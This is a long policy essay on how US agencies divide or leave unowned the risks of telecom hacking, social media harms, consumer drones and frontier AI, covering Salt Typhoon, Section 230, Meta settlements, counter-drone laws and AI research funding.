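In autumn 2024, American officials confirmed that Chinese state hackers, a group Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into several large telephone and internet companies. The White House later put the number of companies at nine or more. The hackers collected records of many people's calls and listened to some of the conversations political figures had. They also reached systems the companies maintained for court-ordered wiretaps.

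A 1994 law requires telephone companies to have those wiretap systems and to prevent unauthorised interception. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the FCC ruled that this law already required carriers to secure their networks against intruders. It also proposed that carriers certify every year that they had a security plan. In November 2025, under a new chairman, Brendan Carr, the FCC voted two to one to withdraw both the ruling and the proposal. The majority argued that the FCC had misread the law and that carriers had agreed to improve their security voluntarily. Anna Gomez, who dissented, said that voluntary cooperation was no substitute for enforceable duties.

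CISA, which Congress created within the Department of Homeland Security in 2018, comes closest to being a national agency for network security. It warns companies about flaws and helps them after attacks, much as CERT did, but with far more money and staff. A 2022 law required CISA to write rules making companies in critical industries report serious incidents within 72 hours, but it missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rules. It lost about a third of its staff in 2025 and had no Senate-confirmed director for most of that year.

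The government also lost the Cyber Safety Review Board, its closest equivalent to the National Transportation Safety Board. Biden had set up the board to investigate major incidents, but it could not compel testimony. In January 2025, the new administration dismissed its members while they were examining Salt Typhoon.

### Was openness worth the price?

Many people would reply that the internet succeeded because no agency controlled it. Anyone could attach a network or invent a service without asking permission, which is partly why the web spread so quickly.

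The handover plan contains some evidence for this view. NSF wanted networks at its exchange points to handle both the internet's protocols and a rival set that the government favoured as an international standard. Hardly anyone wanted the rival set, and NSF had sensibly kept the right to waive the requirement. A regulator with stronger powers might have forced companies to spend years on the rival protocols.

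Private engineers have also made good decisions about security. Vermeer describes how the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, refused an American request to change its protocols to make lawful surveillance easier, warning that the change would harm network security. Vermeer presents the refusal as a disadvantage for the government, but Salt Typhoon's use of the telephone companies' wiretap systems suggests that the warning was sound. In 2008, when the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the domain name system, the main software companies secretly prepared fixes and released them on the same day, without an order from any agency.

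Routing is a harder case for the defenders of private governance. A rule requiring large carriers to check signed records would not stop anyone from starting a website or connecting a network, so the internet could have had that protection and stayed open. Such a rule would have been difficult to write in 1995 because the remedy did not yet exist. Vermeer calls this the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to change when its risks are hardest to see. He declines to judge whether stronger government control would have been better. But Congress could have given an agency the power in 1995 to set security rules later, as it had for nuclear reactors.

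A regulator might not have eliminated the American delay in signing routes, since European networks signed more of theirs mostly without being legally required to. Part of the delay came from organisations that had received their addresses before the current registry, the American Registry for Internet Numbers, opened in 1997. They had to sign a contract with the registry before they could use its service for signed records, and many, including federal agencies, were slow to do so.

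## Social media: harms divided among agencies, states and courts

Private investors paid for the large social media companies, which grew on the internet after the government had handed it to industry. Mark Zuckerberg started Facebook at Harvard in 2004, and advertisers have supplied nearly all of its income. The company, now called Meta, had revenue of $201 billion in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram* (2026). The armed forces and health departments buy some of the advertisements, but losing them would barely affect Meta's revenue. Because the government had neither built the platforms nor bought much of their advertising, it needed legislation to control the companies, but the best-known law on the subject protects them from lawsuits.

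### Section 230

In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's allegedly defamatory message because Prodigy screened its message boards. Four years earlier, a federal judge had ruled that a rival, CompuServe, was not liable for content it did not screen. These rulings gave companies a reason to leave everything up. Congress removed that reason with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996.

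Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, as published on GovInfo, gives online services two main protections. First, courts may not treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If someone posts a false accusation on Facebook, for example, the victim can sue the author but not Facebook, even if Facebook knew about the post and left it up. Second, a service is not liable for removing, in good faith, material it considers objectionable.

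EFF's *Section 230* (2023), a summary by a civil liberties group that supports the law, acknowledges limits to its protection. The law does not cover what a company writes itself, or block federal prosecutions, copyright claims or, since 2018, some claims over sex trafficking. Whether it covers product design is less settled. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap over a camera filter that displayed the user's speed, after their sons had died in a car travelling at up to 123 miles an hour. The court held that section 230 did not apply because the parents' complaint was about Snap's own product.

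Section 230 does not prevent Congress from creating a regulator. In 2025 Congress passed a law that gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images published without the consent of the person in them, and told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to enforce it. But no agency has a general duty to deal with the dangers of social media.

### Privacy and the Federal Trade Commission

The FTC became the default enforcer because the law it enforces covers nearly every business. Congress founded the agency in 1914, and it can act against unfair or deceptive practices, such as breaking a promise about customers' data. A federal law covers the data of children under 13, but the country has no general federal privacy law. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for deceiving customers the first time. It must obtain an order against the company, and can then seek penalties if the company violates the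 order.

Facebook accepted such an order in 2012, after the FTC accused it of publicly sharing some information it had told users they could keep private. A personality quiz later collected data from about 87 million profiles, and the data ended up with Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. On 24 July 2019 the FTC (2019) announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion for violating the order and accept new restrictions. Facebook's directors had to set up a privacy committee, and Zuckerberg had to certify compliance every quarter.

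Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement because they thought it left Facebook's business of collecting data for advertising largely intact. Consumer Reports (2019) welcomed the penalty but said Congress needed to give the FTC more authority and money. The order let the FTC supervise Facebook closely but did not apply to Facebook's competitors.

States can enforce their own consumer laws, and New Mexico went to trial over the same scandal. ETV Bharat's *New Mexico Jury Finds Facebook Liable For Deceiving Users About Privacy Protections* (2026) reports that on 25 September 2026 jurors found more than 43 million violations. A judge set the penalty at $25 billion the following month, and Meta said it would appeal, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). The penalty was under $600 per violation, while the state had asked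 for $5,000. It was still five times what the FTC obtained for the whole country, although New Mexico has only about two million people. Penalties vary this widely when each enforcer applies its own law to the same conduct.

### Foreign influence

Before the 2016 election, a Russian company ran social media accounts that posed as American. Facebook estimated that 126 million people might have seen the posts. Federal prosecutors charged 13 Russians in 2018, but none has stood trial. Several agencies set up units to detect the next campaign.

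| Unit | Its work | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| FBI Foreign Influence Task Force, from 2017 | Investigated covert campaigns and warned companies about suspicious accounts | Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it in February 2025 |
| Election and disinformation staff at the cybersecurity agency CISA, from 2018 | Helped election officials, and in 2020 passed their reports of false posts to platforms | CISA put staff on leave in February 2025 and halted the work |
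| State Department's Global Engagement Center, from 2016 | Tracked foreign propaganda aimed at other countries | Congress let its mandate lapse in December 2024, and the department closed its successor in April 2025 |
| Foreign Malign Influence Center, under the Director of National Intelligence, from 2022 | Coordinated intelligence about influence campaigns | The director announced in August 2025 that she would close it and move its main functions elsewhere |

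These units shared what they knew with the platforms, but none could order a company to remove a post. The companies decided what to do. Republicans accused officials of using these contacts to suppress conservative opinions, and Bondi gave the risk of abuse as one reason for disbanding the FBI's task force. People who had worked on election security objected that foreign governments had not stopped trying to interfere.

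The damage the campaigns did is hard to measure. Gregory Eady and colleagues reported in 2023 that 1 percent of the American Twitter users they studied accounted for 70 percent of the exposure to Russian accounts in 2016. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in users' attitudes or voting. Their study covered one platform and could not rule out other effects, such as the effects of the e-mails that Russian hackers stole and leaked.

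### How far officials may go

The First Amendment prevents the government from banning most speech, including most false speech, and officials may not threaten companies into removing that speech for them. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users accused the Biden administration of doing this with posts about COVID-19 and elections. In July 2023 a federal judge barred many officials from urging platforms to remove lawful posts, and an appeals court upheld a narrower version of his order.

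The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court in *Murthy v. Missouri* in June 2024, by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue. The platforms had their own rules and had begun removing similar posts before many of the times officials contacted them, so the plaintiffs could not show that officials had caused the removals or were likely to cause more. The court therefore did not decide when persuading a platform becomes coercing it, and officials who want to warn a company about a foreign campaign still have no clear rule.

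The Trump administration settled the case by consent decree in March 2026. Eric Schmitt, who had brought it as Missouri's attorney general, said the settlement proved that the government had censored Americans. DiResta, in *Participation Trophies and Million-Dollar Verdicts*, points out that the decree is expressly not an admission. The International Center for Law & Economics, in *Treating Speech as a Bug, Not a Feature*, expects the decree to set little precedent.

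Five days after *Murthy*, the Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* that a platform makes its own expressive choices when it selects and arranges posts for a feed. A federal social media regulator could probably inspect how companies handle data or make them honour their promises, but it could not tell them which lawful opinions to carry. Courts would closely examine any rule about feeds.

### Children and teenagers

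Vivek Murthy, the lead defendant in that case, was Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health. In May 2023 he warned that nobody could yet conclude that social media was sufficiently safe for children. A year later he asked for warning labels like those on cigarettes, but only Congress could require them nationally. His office could publish advice but had no power to inspect companies or change their products.

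Many states passed their own laws, often requiring parental consent or proof of age. Federal judges struck down laws in Arkansas and Ohio in 2025 on free-speech grounds. The Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce a similar law that August while a challenge continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that it was probably unconstitutional. Other countries have gone further. OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) reports that Australia has banned children under 16 from social media, while France's law for under-15s was blocked on constitutional grounds in August 2026.

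In the United States, lawsuits changed the products more than statutes did. A 20-year-old woman known as Kaley told a Los Angeles jury that she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that the platforms had worsened her depression. According to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*, the court told jurors to ignore the content she saw, because of section 230. Her lawyers focused on features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. They had to prove that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, but not that it was the only cause.

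On 25 March 2026, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded the plaintiff $6 million, with Meta responsible for 70 percent, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. The judge refused to overturn the verdict, and both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). On 24 March, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about child safety. A judge there later added $567 million to repair the harm, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

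A larger case reached trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August. The states accused Meta of designing features that made children use its apps compulsively and of lying about the risks. The federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had already relied on section 230 to dismiss some of their claims. The James Madison Institute, a think tank critical of the lawsuit, lists the personalised feed, endless scrolling and notifications among the features she excluded. The Los Angeles jury had heard about some of the same features, so whether a company's design is protected can depend on the court.

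Meta settled on 26 August with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. It will pay at least $12 billion over ten years, and up to about $17 billion. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, describes a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. for users under 18, both of which only a parent can lift. Meta must also silence notifications during school hours and offer a feed that does not use personal data to choose posts. An independent auditor will have wide access to information and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. Judge Gonzalez Rogers has approved the agreement, according to News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026).

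The states obtained restrictions on Meta's notifications and feeds that they might not have won at trial. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan) calls them a framework that lawmakers had long wanted but could not require. *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal* (Kosseff, 2026) objects that some of the terms restrict speech in ways the states could not impose directly. A successful challenge is less likely because Meta agreed to the terms, but teenagers who lose access had no say in them.

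About $5 billion of the money Meta agreed to pay the states depends on TikTok and YouTube accepting similar terms. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) defends this condition by saying that teenagers who face limits on one app move to another. In *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, Keller (2026) found no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose rules on its competitors. In September TikTok promised Alabama $116.2 million, and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle. Meta's argument for common rules is reasonable, but a regulator could write them without a financial interest in which companies joined.

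The attorneys general now have some of a risk owner's powers over Meta, including an auditor and rules that a court can enforce, but only over its treatment of minors and for a limited time. Florida rejected the deal as too small and plans to go to trial. Individuals and school districts have about 9,800 other cases pending, according to Morris's *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*. Snap settled with two teenagers on 2 November. Later that month, NTV's *YouTube'dan öğrenci bağımlılığı davalarında 3 milyar dolarlık uzlaşma* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that YouTube was close to paying school districts about $3 billion.

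### What researchers know about the harm to minors

A jury decides whether a product harmed a particular person, not whether social media has made teenagers as a group less healthy. In December 2023, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded that the research did not show that social media causes changes in adolescent health across the population, though it accepted that some young people come to harm.

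Most studies compare heavy and light users at one point in time. The Surgeon General cited a study in which adolescents who spent more than three hours a day on social media had about twice the risk of symptoms of depression and anxiety. But unhappiness may also lead teenagers to spend more time online. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being.

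Better evidence of causation comes from Facebook's early years, when it opened to one college after another. Luca Braghieri and colleagues compared students before and after Facebook reached their colleges and found that mental health worsened. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid adults to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018, and their well-being improved slightly. Both studies are evidence of some causal effect, but neither involved young teenagers or today's video feeds. Companies hold much of the data that would help researchers study these effects, and no American agency can routinely make them share it.

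### TikTok, the exception

ByteDance, a Chinese company, owned TikTok, which had about 170 million American users. Members of Congress feared that the Chinese government could demand data about those users or secretly influence what they saw. The House passed a bill in March 2024, eight days after its introduction, and President Biden signed a version of it on 24 April. Under the law, ByteDance had to sell TikTok's American business by 19 January 2025. If it did not, app stores and hosting companies that kept serving TikTok would face penalties of up to $5,000 per user. The Justice Department would enforce the law, and the president would decide whether a sale had ended Chinese control.

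The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline. The Court relied on the danger to users' data and avoided judging the content TikTok showed them. TikTok went offline for a few hours, but President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law and extended that instruction for a year. In January 2026, a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese investors took over the American app. ByteDance kept just under 20 percent and licensed its recommendation system to the venture. Critics doubted that the deal satisfied the law, which forbids cooperation with ByteDance on the recommendation system.

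Foreign ownership was easier to legislate against than domestic harms. The government had long restricted foreign ownership of broadcasters, and a committee of federal agencies already reviewed foreign investments for security risks. The remedy was also simple, because a sale would leave users free to post what they liked. The parties disagreed about what the domestic harms were, since many Democrats thought platforms removed too little content and many Republicans thought they removed too much.

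Protecting children online won broad support in the Senate, which voted 91–3 in July 2024 for a bill that would have required platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. The House never voted on it. American companies lobbied against the bill, and civil liberties groups feared that officials would use it to suppress lawful material. The TikTok law did not address addictive design, regardless of who owned the app, and state attorneys general are still suing TikTok over its design.

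### Whether Congress failed or chose

Supporters of section 230 can argue that Congress meant to keep government out, since it wrote in the statute that it wanted the internet "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". Reason (2026) warns that the recent verdicts give authorities a new way to punish platforms for their users' speech. Governments of either party could misuse a powerful speech regulator, and the dispute over the FBI's contacts gives both sides reason to worry about that.

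Concern about government control of speech explains why there is no censor better than it explains why privacy enforcement is weak. A rule against selling location data, or a duty to let auditors test safety claims, would not require officials to judge anyone's opinions. Congress has debated a general privacy law for decades without passing one, partly because members disagreed about whether it should override stricter state laws. In 1996, Congress was also thinking of message boards, several years before companies built feeds that choose posts for each user.

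In the European Union, a single body, the European Commission, has supervised the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act since 2023. It can demand information, inspect premises and fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide revenue. In December 2025 it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for a misleading verification badge, an inadequate record of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. None of those charges concerned which opinions X allowed, but Marco Rubio, the American Secretary of State, called the fine an attack on American technology companies.

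## Consumer drones: who may stop one

Armed forces flew unmanned aircraft for decades before the public could buy them in shops. The United States Air Force's Predator, which first flew in 1994, cost several million dollars and needed a runway. Hobbyists and start-ups built the small four-rotor drones that became popular after 2010. They used motion sensors and batteries that the mobile phone industry had made cheap, and steered the drones with signals from the Pentagon's Global Positioning System.

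DJI, which Frank Wang founded in Shenzhen, China, in 2006, soon dominated the market. In January 2013 it launched the Phantom, a ready-to-fly drone, for $679. The American company 3D Robotics released a competing model for about $1,000 in 2015. DJI cut its prices, and 3D Robotics stopped making drones the next year. By 2024 DJI was selling a small camera drone for $199. Most estimates put its share of the American market at 70 to 80 percent, while TechEBlog's *FCC Foreign-Made Drone US Ban*, a weaker source, puts it at 90 percent.

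The Army told its units to stop using DJI products in 2017, and the Interior Department grounded its fleet of about 800 mostly Chinese-made drones in 2020. Neither decision hurt DJI much, because the federal government was a minor customer and the company sold mainly to the public. By December 2024 people had registered more than a million drones with the FAA, according to Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026).

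A careless pilot can fly a drone into an airliner, and a malicious one can use it to spy, smuggle or attack. The FAA took responsibility for the risk of collisions from the start, but no agency had a general duty to stop deliberate misuse, and for years most had no clear legal right to try.

### A drone is an aircraft

The FAA already managed the airspace, so to regulate drones it needed only to establish that they were aircraft. In 2011 Raphael Pirker flew a small foam plane around the University of Virginia to make a promotional film, and the FAA later tried to fine him $10,000 for reckless flying. Pirker argued that a model plane was not an aircraft. A judge at the National Transportation Safety Board agreed with him, but the full board overruled the judge in November 2014, and Pirker settled for $1,100.

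The FAA began requiring owners to register their drones in December 2015. Its 2016 rules generally required small commercial drones to stay below 400 feet and within sight of the pilot. In 2017, a court struck down registration for hobbyists because Congress had limited the agency's power over model aircraft. Congress restored the requirement within months. Most drones must now broadcast their identity and position.

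These rules have not kept drones away from other aircraft. Airline pilots reported an average of more than 100 sightings a month between 2016 and 2019, according to Congressional Research Service figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Domestic Use of DoD Drones*. In January 2025 a hobbyist lost sight of his drone over Los Angeles, and it tore a hole in the wing of a plane fighting wildfires. Investigators found him and he pleaded guilty. The FAA can punish a drone pilot afterwards, but it has no means of bringing down a drone in flight.

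DJI's software blocked take-offs near airports and other sensitive sites, although no American rule required this. In January 2025 the company replaced most of those blocks with warnings that the pilot could dismiss.

### Why shooting one down could be a crime

Classifying drones as aircraft gave the FAA authority over them, but it also gave them the legal protection that airliners have. This may limit what the head of security at a football stadium can do when a drone approaches the crowd. In a joint advisory, FAA, DOJ, FCC and DHS (2020) warned local police and private companies that most ways of dealing with a drone might break federal law.

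| Action | Law it might break |
|---|---|
| Track the drone by radar | Radio law, if the operator has no FCC licence |
| Intercept its radio signals to identify it | The laws on wiretapping and on recording signalling data |
| Jam its controls or satellite navigation | The bans on jammers, radio interference and satellite interference |
| Hack into it and land it | The laws on computer fraud and aircraft piracy |
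| Shoot it down or damage it with a net | The Aircraft Sabotage Act |

The advisory did not cover what police might do in an emergency, and prosecutors might well have declined to charge someone who had saved a crowd. But a police chief could hardly buy equipment and train officers on that assumption. There were also good reasons for the laws, since a jammer can interfere with emergency calls and the navigation of passing aircraft.

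This obstacle was the same whoever built the drone. The sabotage law defines an aircraft as any "civil, military or public contrivance" designed to fly, so it would also have protected a drone from a government factory. Private manufacturers made the problem much larger by making drones that almost anyone could get.

The FAA and the Justice Department could not waive these laws for other agencies, so each agency had to ask Congress for an exemption. The Defense and Energy Departments obtained theirs on 23 December 2016. At first the Pentagon could protect only sites connected with nuclear deterrence, missile defence and military space operations. *Congress Report 115-332* (U.S. Senate, 2018) describes how Congress then added sites for other missions, including air defence and special operations. The Energy Department could protect the government's stores of special nuclear material, such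 as plutonium.

Homeland Security and Justice received their exemption on 5 October 2018. They could protect federal buildings, courts, prisons and major public events, and could help local police at a mass gathering if the governor asked. The Biden administration's *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems National Action Plan Legislative Proposal* (2022) continued this approach, with separate sections for the State Department, the CIA, NASA and the FAA as well as the agencies that already had powers. Congress did not adopt it.

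Congress granted the 2018 powers for only four years. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft* list nine renewals between December 2022 and March 2025, one of which added only five weeks. On 20 December 2024, the day one renewal ran out, the Senate passed the *Counter-UAS Authority Extension Act* (2024), which would have extended the powers until the following September. A different law, enacted the next day, extended them only until March. The powers expired on 30 September 2025, at the start of a long government shutdown, and probably were not renewed for some weeks.

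### Langley and New Jersey

On 6 December 2023, unidentified drones began flying over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, home to a squadron of F-22 fighters, and they returned repeatedly over 17 days. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2024 that officials had considered several responses and found a problem with each. Jamming might disrupt emergency calls and Wi-Fi nearby. An FAA official thought a directed-energy weapon was too risky for airliners during the Christmas season. Someone suggested that the Coast Guard fire nets at the drones, but it might not have had the authority. The armed forces could shoot only if the drones posed an imminent threat, and watching the base did not count as one. The Air Force moved some of the fighters elsewhere. Nobody has publicly identified who flew the drones.

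Drones have flown over many bases besides Langley. General Gregory Guillot, who commands the defence of North America, told senators in February 2025 that the armed forces had detected drones 350 times over about 100 American bases in the previous year. Only about half of the country's bases qualified for protection under the Pentagon's exemption. In testimony that May, the Georgetown law professor Donohue (2025) also pointed out that the military's powers depended on location.

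Some of the confusion came from the Pentagon's own instructions. In December 2024 Congress ordered the Pentagon to consolidate years of overlapping memoranda and have every base commander write a local procedure, according to the notes to the U.S. Code.

In New Jersey, the authorities mostly could not identify what they were looking at. From 18 November 2024, residents reported lights in the night sky, some of them near Picatinny Arsenal, an Army research site. On 10 December, an FBI official told a House hearing that the bureau did not know who was responsible. On 16 December, the FBI, Homeland Security, the FAA and the Pentagon said that more than 5,000 tips had produced about 100 leads. They said people had seen lawful drones, crewed aircraft and stars.

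When people reported drones over New Jersey in late 2024, state police could watch the sky but had no clear authority to jam or seize a drone. Alejandro Mayorkas, the Secretary of Homeland Security, asked Congress to give state and local agencies that power, while the FAA banned drone flights over parts of the state for a month. In January 2025 the White House said the FAA had authorised many of the reported flights, for research and other purposes. The episode is therefore better evidence of the need for reliable detection than of the need to give more people weapons against drones, since officers with permission to shoot might have fired at a crewed aircraft.

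### El Paso: two agencies in the same airspace

Late on 10 February 2026 the FAA closed the airspace over El Paso, Texas, for what it said would be ten days, but reopened it within hours. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed an incursion by Mexican cartels' drones, Fortune (2026) reported, but officials speaking anonymously described a dispute inside the government.

ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser* (2026) reported that Homeland Security had used a military laser a few days earlier to shoot down an object near Fort Bliss, an Army base beside El Paso. One source said the object was a balloon. *Pentagon-FAA dispute over lasers to thwart cartel drones led to airspace closure* (Lee and Boak, 2026) traced the shutdown to the Pentagon's plans to test the laser. Sources told DW that the FAA and the Pentagon had arranged to discuss it on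 20 February, but that the Army went ahead without the FAA's approval.

Both sides had a legitimate job to do. Congress had required the departments with counter-drone powers to coordinate with the FAA, but had specified that neither side gained the other's authority. If the Transportation Department warns that a military system endangers civil aviation, the Pentagon must consult it about reducing the danger, but the law does not say that the Pentagon must wait for permission. The FAA could not order the laser switched off, so it removed the aircraft the laser might have hit.

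A later closure, at Fort Hancock, Texas, reportedly followed an even clearer failure of coordination. The online encyclopedia article *2026 Texas and New Mexico airspace closures* reports that the armed forces used a laser to bring down a drone belonging to Customs and Border Protection, part of Homeland Security.

### More people with permission

President Trump had already tried to improve coordination. On 6 June 2025 he signed an executive order that set up a White House task force on airspace and required the FAA to propose rules for restricting drones over sensitive sites such as power stations. Congress had asked for such rules in 2016.

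That August the Pentagon created Joint Interagency Task Force 401 to direct its counter-drone work. It replaced an Army-run office responsible for coordinating the services' efforts (Congressional Research Service, 2025). A Pentagon announcement from October 2026, reprinted in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, requires any official who refuses a request to use a counter-drone system to send the task force written reasons. If an official does not answer within 30 days, the person who asked must notify the Defense Secretary's office. These rules make it harder for Pentagon officials to delay, but they give the department no new legal powers.

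Congress created new powers to stop drones in the SAFER SKIES Act and a related provision, both part of the defence law of 18 December 2025. Under the amended U.S. Code, the Pentagon can now protect any base that is closed to the public if the Secretary certifies it as critical to national defence. Homeland Security and Justice can act to protect the public generally. State and local police and prison staff can also stop drones once they have had federal training.

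Governors had wanted this for years. The National Governors Association complained in *Governors Applaud Congressional Action on Drone Threats* that federal law had prevented states from acting. The football World Cup, which opened on 11 June 2026 with 11 American host cities, made the matter urgent. ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026) reports that officials counted more than 600 drone incursions around the American venues by 20 June and acknowledged that federal teams could not deal with the whole problem.

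The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) sets out the many conditions on the police powers. Before jamming, seizing or shooting down drones, officers must take a two-week course at an FBI centre in Alabama. They may use only equipment from a federal list, must notify the FAA within five minutes of activating it, and must report any action within 48 hours. By 1 July 2026 the centre had trained 61 officers from 46 of the country's roughly 18,000 police forces. An agency that knowingly acts without the required federal coordination risks a fine of up to $100,000.

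Police also need the FCC's authorisation to operate a system that emits radio waves, as the FCC (2026) confirmed that July. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Agencies Establish Framework for State, Local Counter-Drone Operations* (2026), CTIA, which represents wireless companies, asked the FCC's bureaus to reconsider a ruling they had made, arguing that it departed from the commission's interpretation of jamming.

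### Closing the market to new foreign models

Other officials worried that DJI, a Chinese company, could pass Americans' data to the Chinese government, or that China could cut off supplies in a crisis. DJI denied sharing data in this way and asked for an audit. In December 2024 Congress gave national security agencies a year to clear DJI and a smaller Chinese company, Autel. If none did, the FCC had to put both on its Covered List of equipment it considers a security risk.

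On 22 December 2025 the FCC went further and listed all foreign-made drones and critical drone components. According to Reuters' *US Blocks Import, Sale of DJI, Other Foreign Drones* (2025), every new model needs the commission's approval because it contains a radio, and listed products cannot get that approval. The law firm Pillsbury says the Defense and Homeland Security departments can grant exemptions.

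The restriction may help American manufacturers and reduce dependence on China, but it does little about misuse, because an American-made drone can carry a bomb as easily as an imported one. The FCC (2025) also said that shops could continue to sell models it had already approved and that people could keep flying the drones they owned.

### Still no single owner

No agency owns the risk of deliberate drone misuse, although the FAA owns the risk of collision. If someone used a drone to attack a private chemical plant, the company would have no legal exemption allowing it to stop the drone, and the local police might have no trained officers. The FBI could act only if it had a team close enough, and Congress has never asked the FAA to intercept drones. The White House task force can bring these organisations together, but it cannot make rules for the public, and it has no statutory duty that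 a congressional committee could hold it to.

On 9 November 2026 the departments of Defense, Transportation, Homeland Security, Energy and Justice signed an agreement to coordinate their testing and use of counter-drone systems. MeriTalk's *Five Federal Agencies Agree to Coordinate Counter-Drone Technology, Aviation Safety* reports that the FAA will assess the safety of proposed systems and share its data with the other agencies. The FAA had already assessed the Pentagon's laser when the departments signed the agreement. If the FAA still considers a system unsafe, it can restrict the airspace, as it did in El Paso. The agencies have not published the agreement, according to DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026), so outsiders cannot check who decides when the agencies disagree.

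Congress has divided the power to stop drones among four federal departments and any police force that completes the training. There is a reason to keep aviation safety separate, since an agency that also had to answer for every hostile drone might accept too much danger to airliners, much as the Atomic Energy Commission's interest in building reactors affected its judgment of their safety. But that argument justifies two agencies at most. Most of the powers to stop drones are also temporary. The Pentagon's expire at the end of 2030, those of Homeland Security and Justice in September 2031, and those of the police in December 2031.

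## Why firms and not the government built frontier AI

For about thirty years the Defense Department was the main sponsor of AI research in the United States. In the late 1950s the Navy paid for the perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt developed at Cornell. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting many internal numbers. In 1963 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $2.2 million for a computing project that included an AI group. The agency soon supported similar groups at Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University. Its managers mostly let good researchers pick their own problems.

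US government support for AI research was not steady. In 1969 Congress told the Pentagon to fund only research with a direct military purpose, and in the 1970s DARPA cut several AI projects after disappointing results. DARPA renewed its support in 1983 with Strategic Computing, a programme that spent about $1 billion over ten years on chips, software and demonstrations such as a driverless vehicle. The programme was partly a response to a Japanese plan for intelligent computers, and it fell well short of the machine intelligence its planners wanted.

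Some of DARPA's later work ended up inside large companies. A DARPA project to build an assistant for military staff led to Siri, which Apple bought in 2010. Google hired the leader of the Stanford team that had won DARPA's 2005 race for driverless cars.

### The turn to companies after 2012

In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a neural network in the ImageNet contest, in which programs had to name the objects in photographs. Given five guesses per picture, the Toronto network missed the right answer about 15 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent for the runner-up. The team had trained its network in about a week on two graphics cards that Nvidia sold to video game players for around $500 each. Anyone could buy the same cards, so the government could not restrict this work by controlling a scarce material, as it had done with plutonium.

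One of the three, Geoffrey Hinton, had left the United States for Canada in 1987, partly because he disliked military funding of AI. In March 2013 Google bought the small company he and his two students had formed. Facebook opened an AI laboratory that December, and a month later Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up.

Universities released most of the important machine-learning systems until 2014, according to the 2023 edition of the AI Index, an annual survey from Stanford University. In 2025 companies released 87 of 95 notable models and universities released one, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the latest edition. Five of the remaining seven were joint work between companies and universities. OpenAI led with 19 models, followed by Google with 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba with 11.

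Epoch AI, a research organisation, selects the notable models by hand, based on criteria such as record performance or many citations, so the count does not include every model. The count also changes as Epoch adds older models. Stanford HAI has since raised the American total for 2025 from 50 to 59 and the Chinese total from 30 to 35. Industry's share is still above 90 percent.

### Company money and public money

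*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined 2026 capital spending forecasts of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at $720 billion to $740 billion, or about $2 billion a day. This spending pays for data centres, chips and other long-lasting assets.

Civilian agencies spent roughly $3 billion a year on AI research in the mid-2020s, by the government's count. In January 2023, a federal task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years for a National AI Research Resource, which would give university researchers computing time and data. The National Science Foundation began a much smaller pilot a year later, using computers and services that other agencies and companies contributed.

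| Public programme | Cost per year | Company spending per public dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian federal AI research | About $3 billion | About $240 |
| The research resource, as the task force proposed it | About $430 million | About $1,700 |

The table uses the middle of the companies' range, $730 billion. This comparison overstates the companies' research spending relative to the government's, because their figure includes warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and data centres that answer customers' questions, while the federal figure leaves out military research. International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* cites a New York Times report that most of the companies' spending goes on AI. If only half did, the first ratio would still be about 120 to 1.

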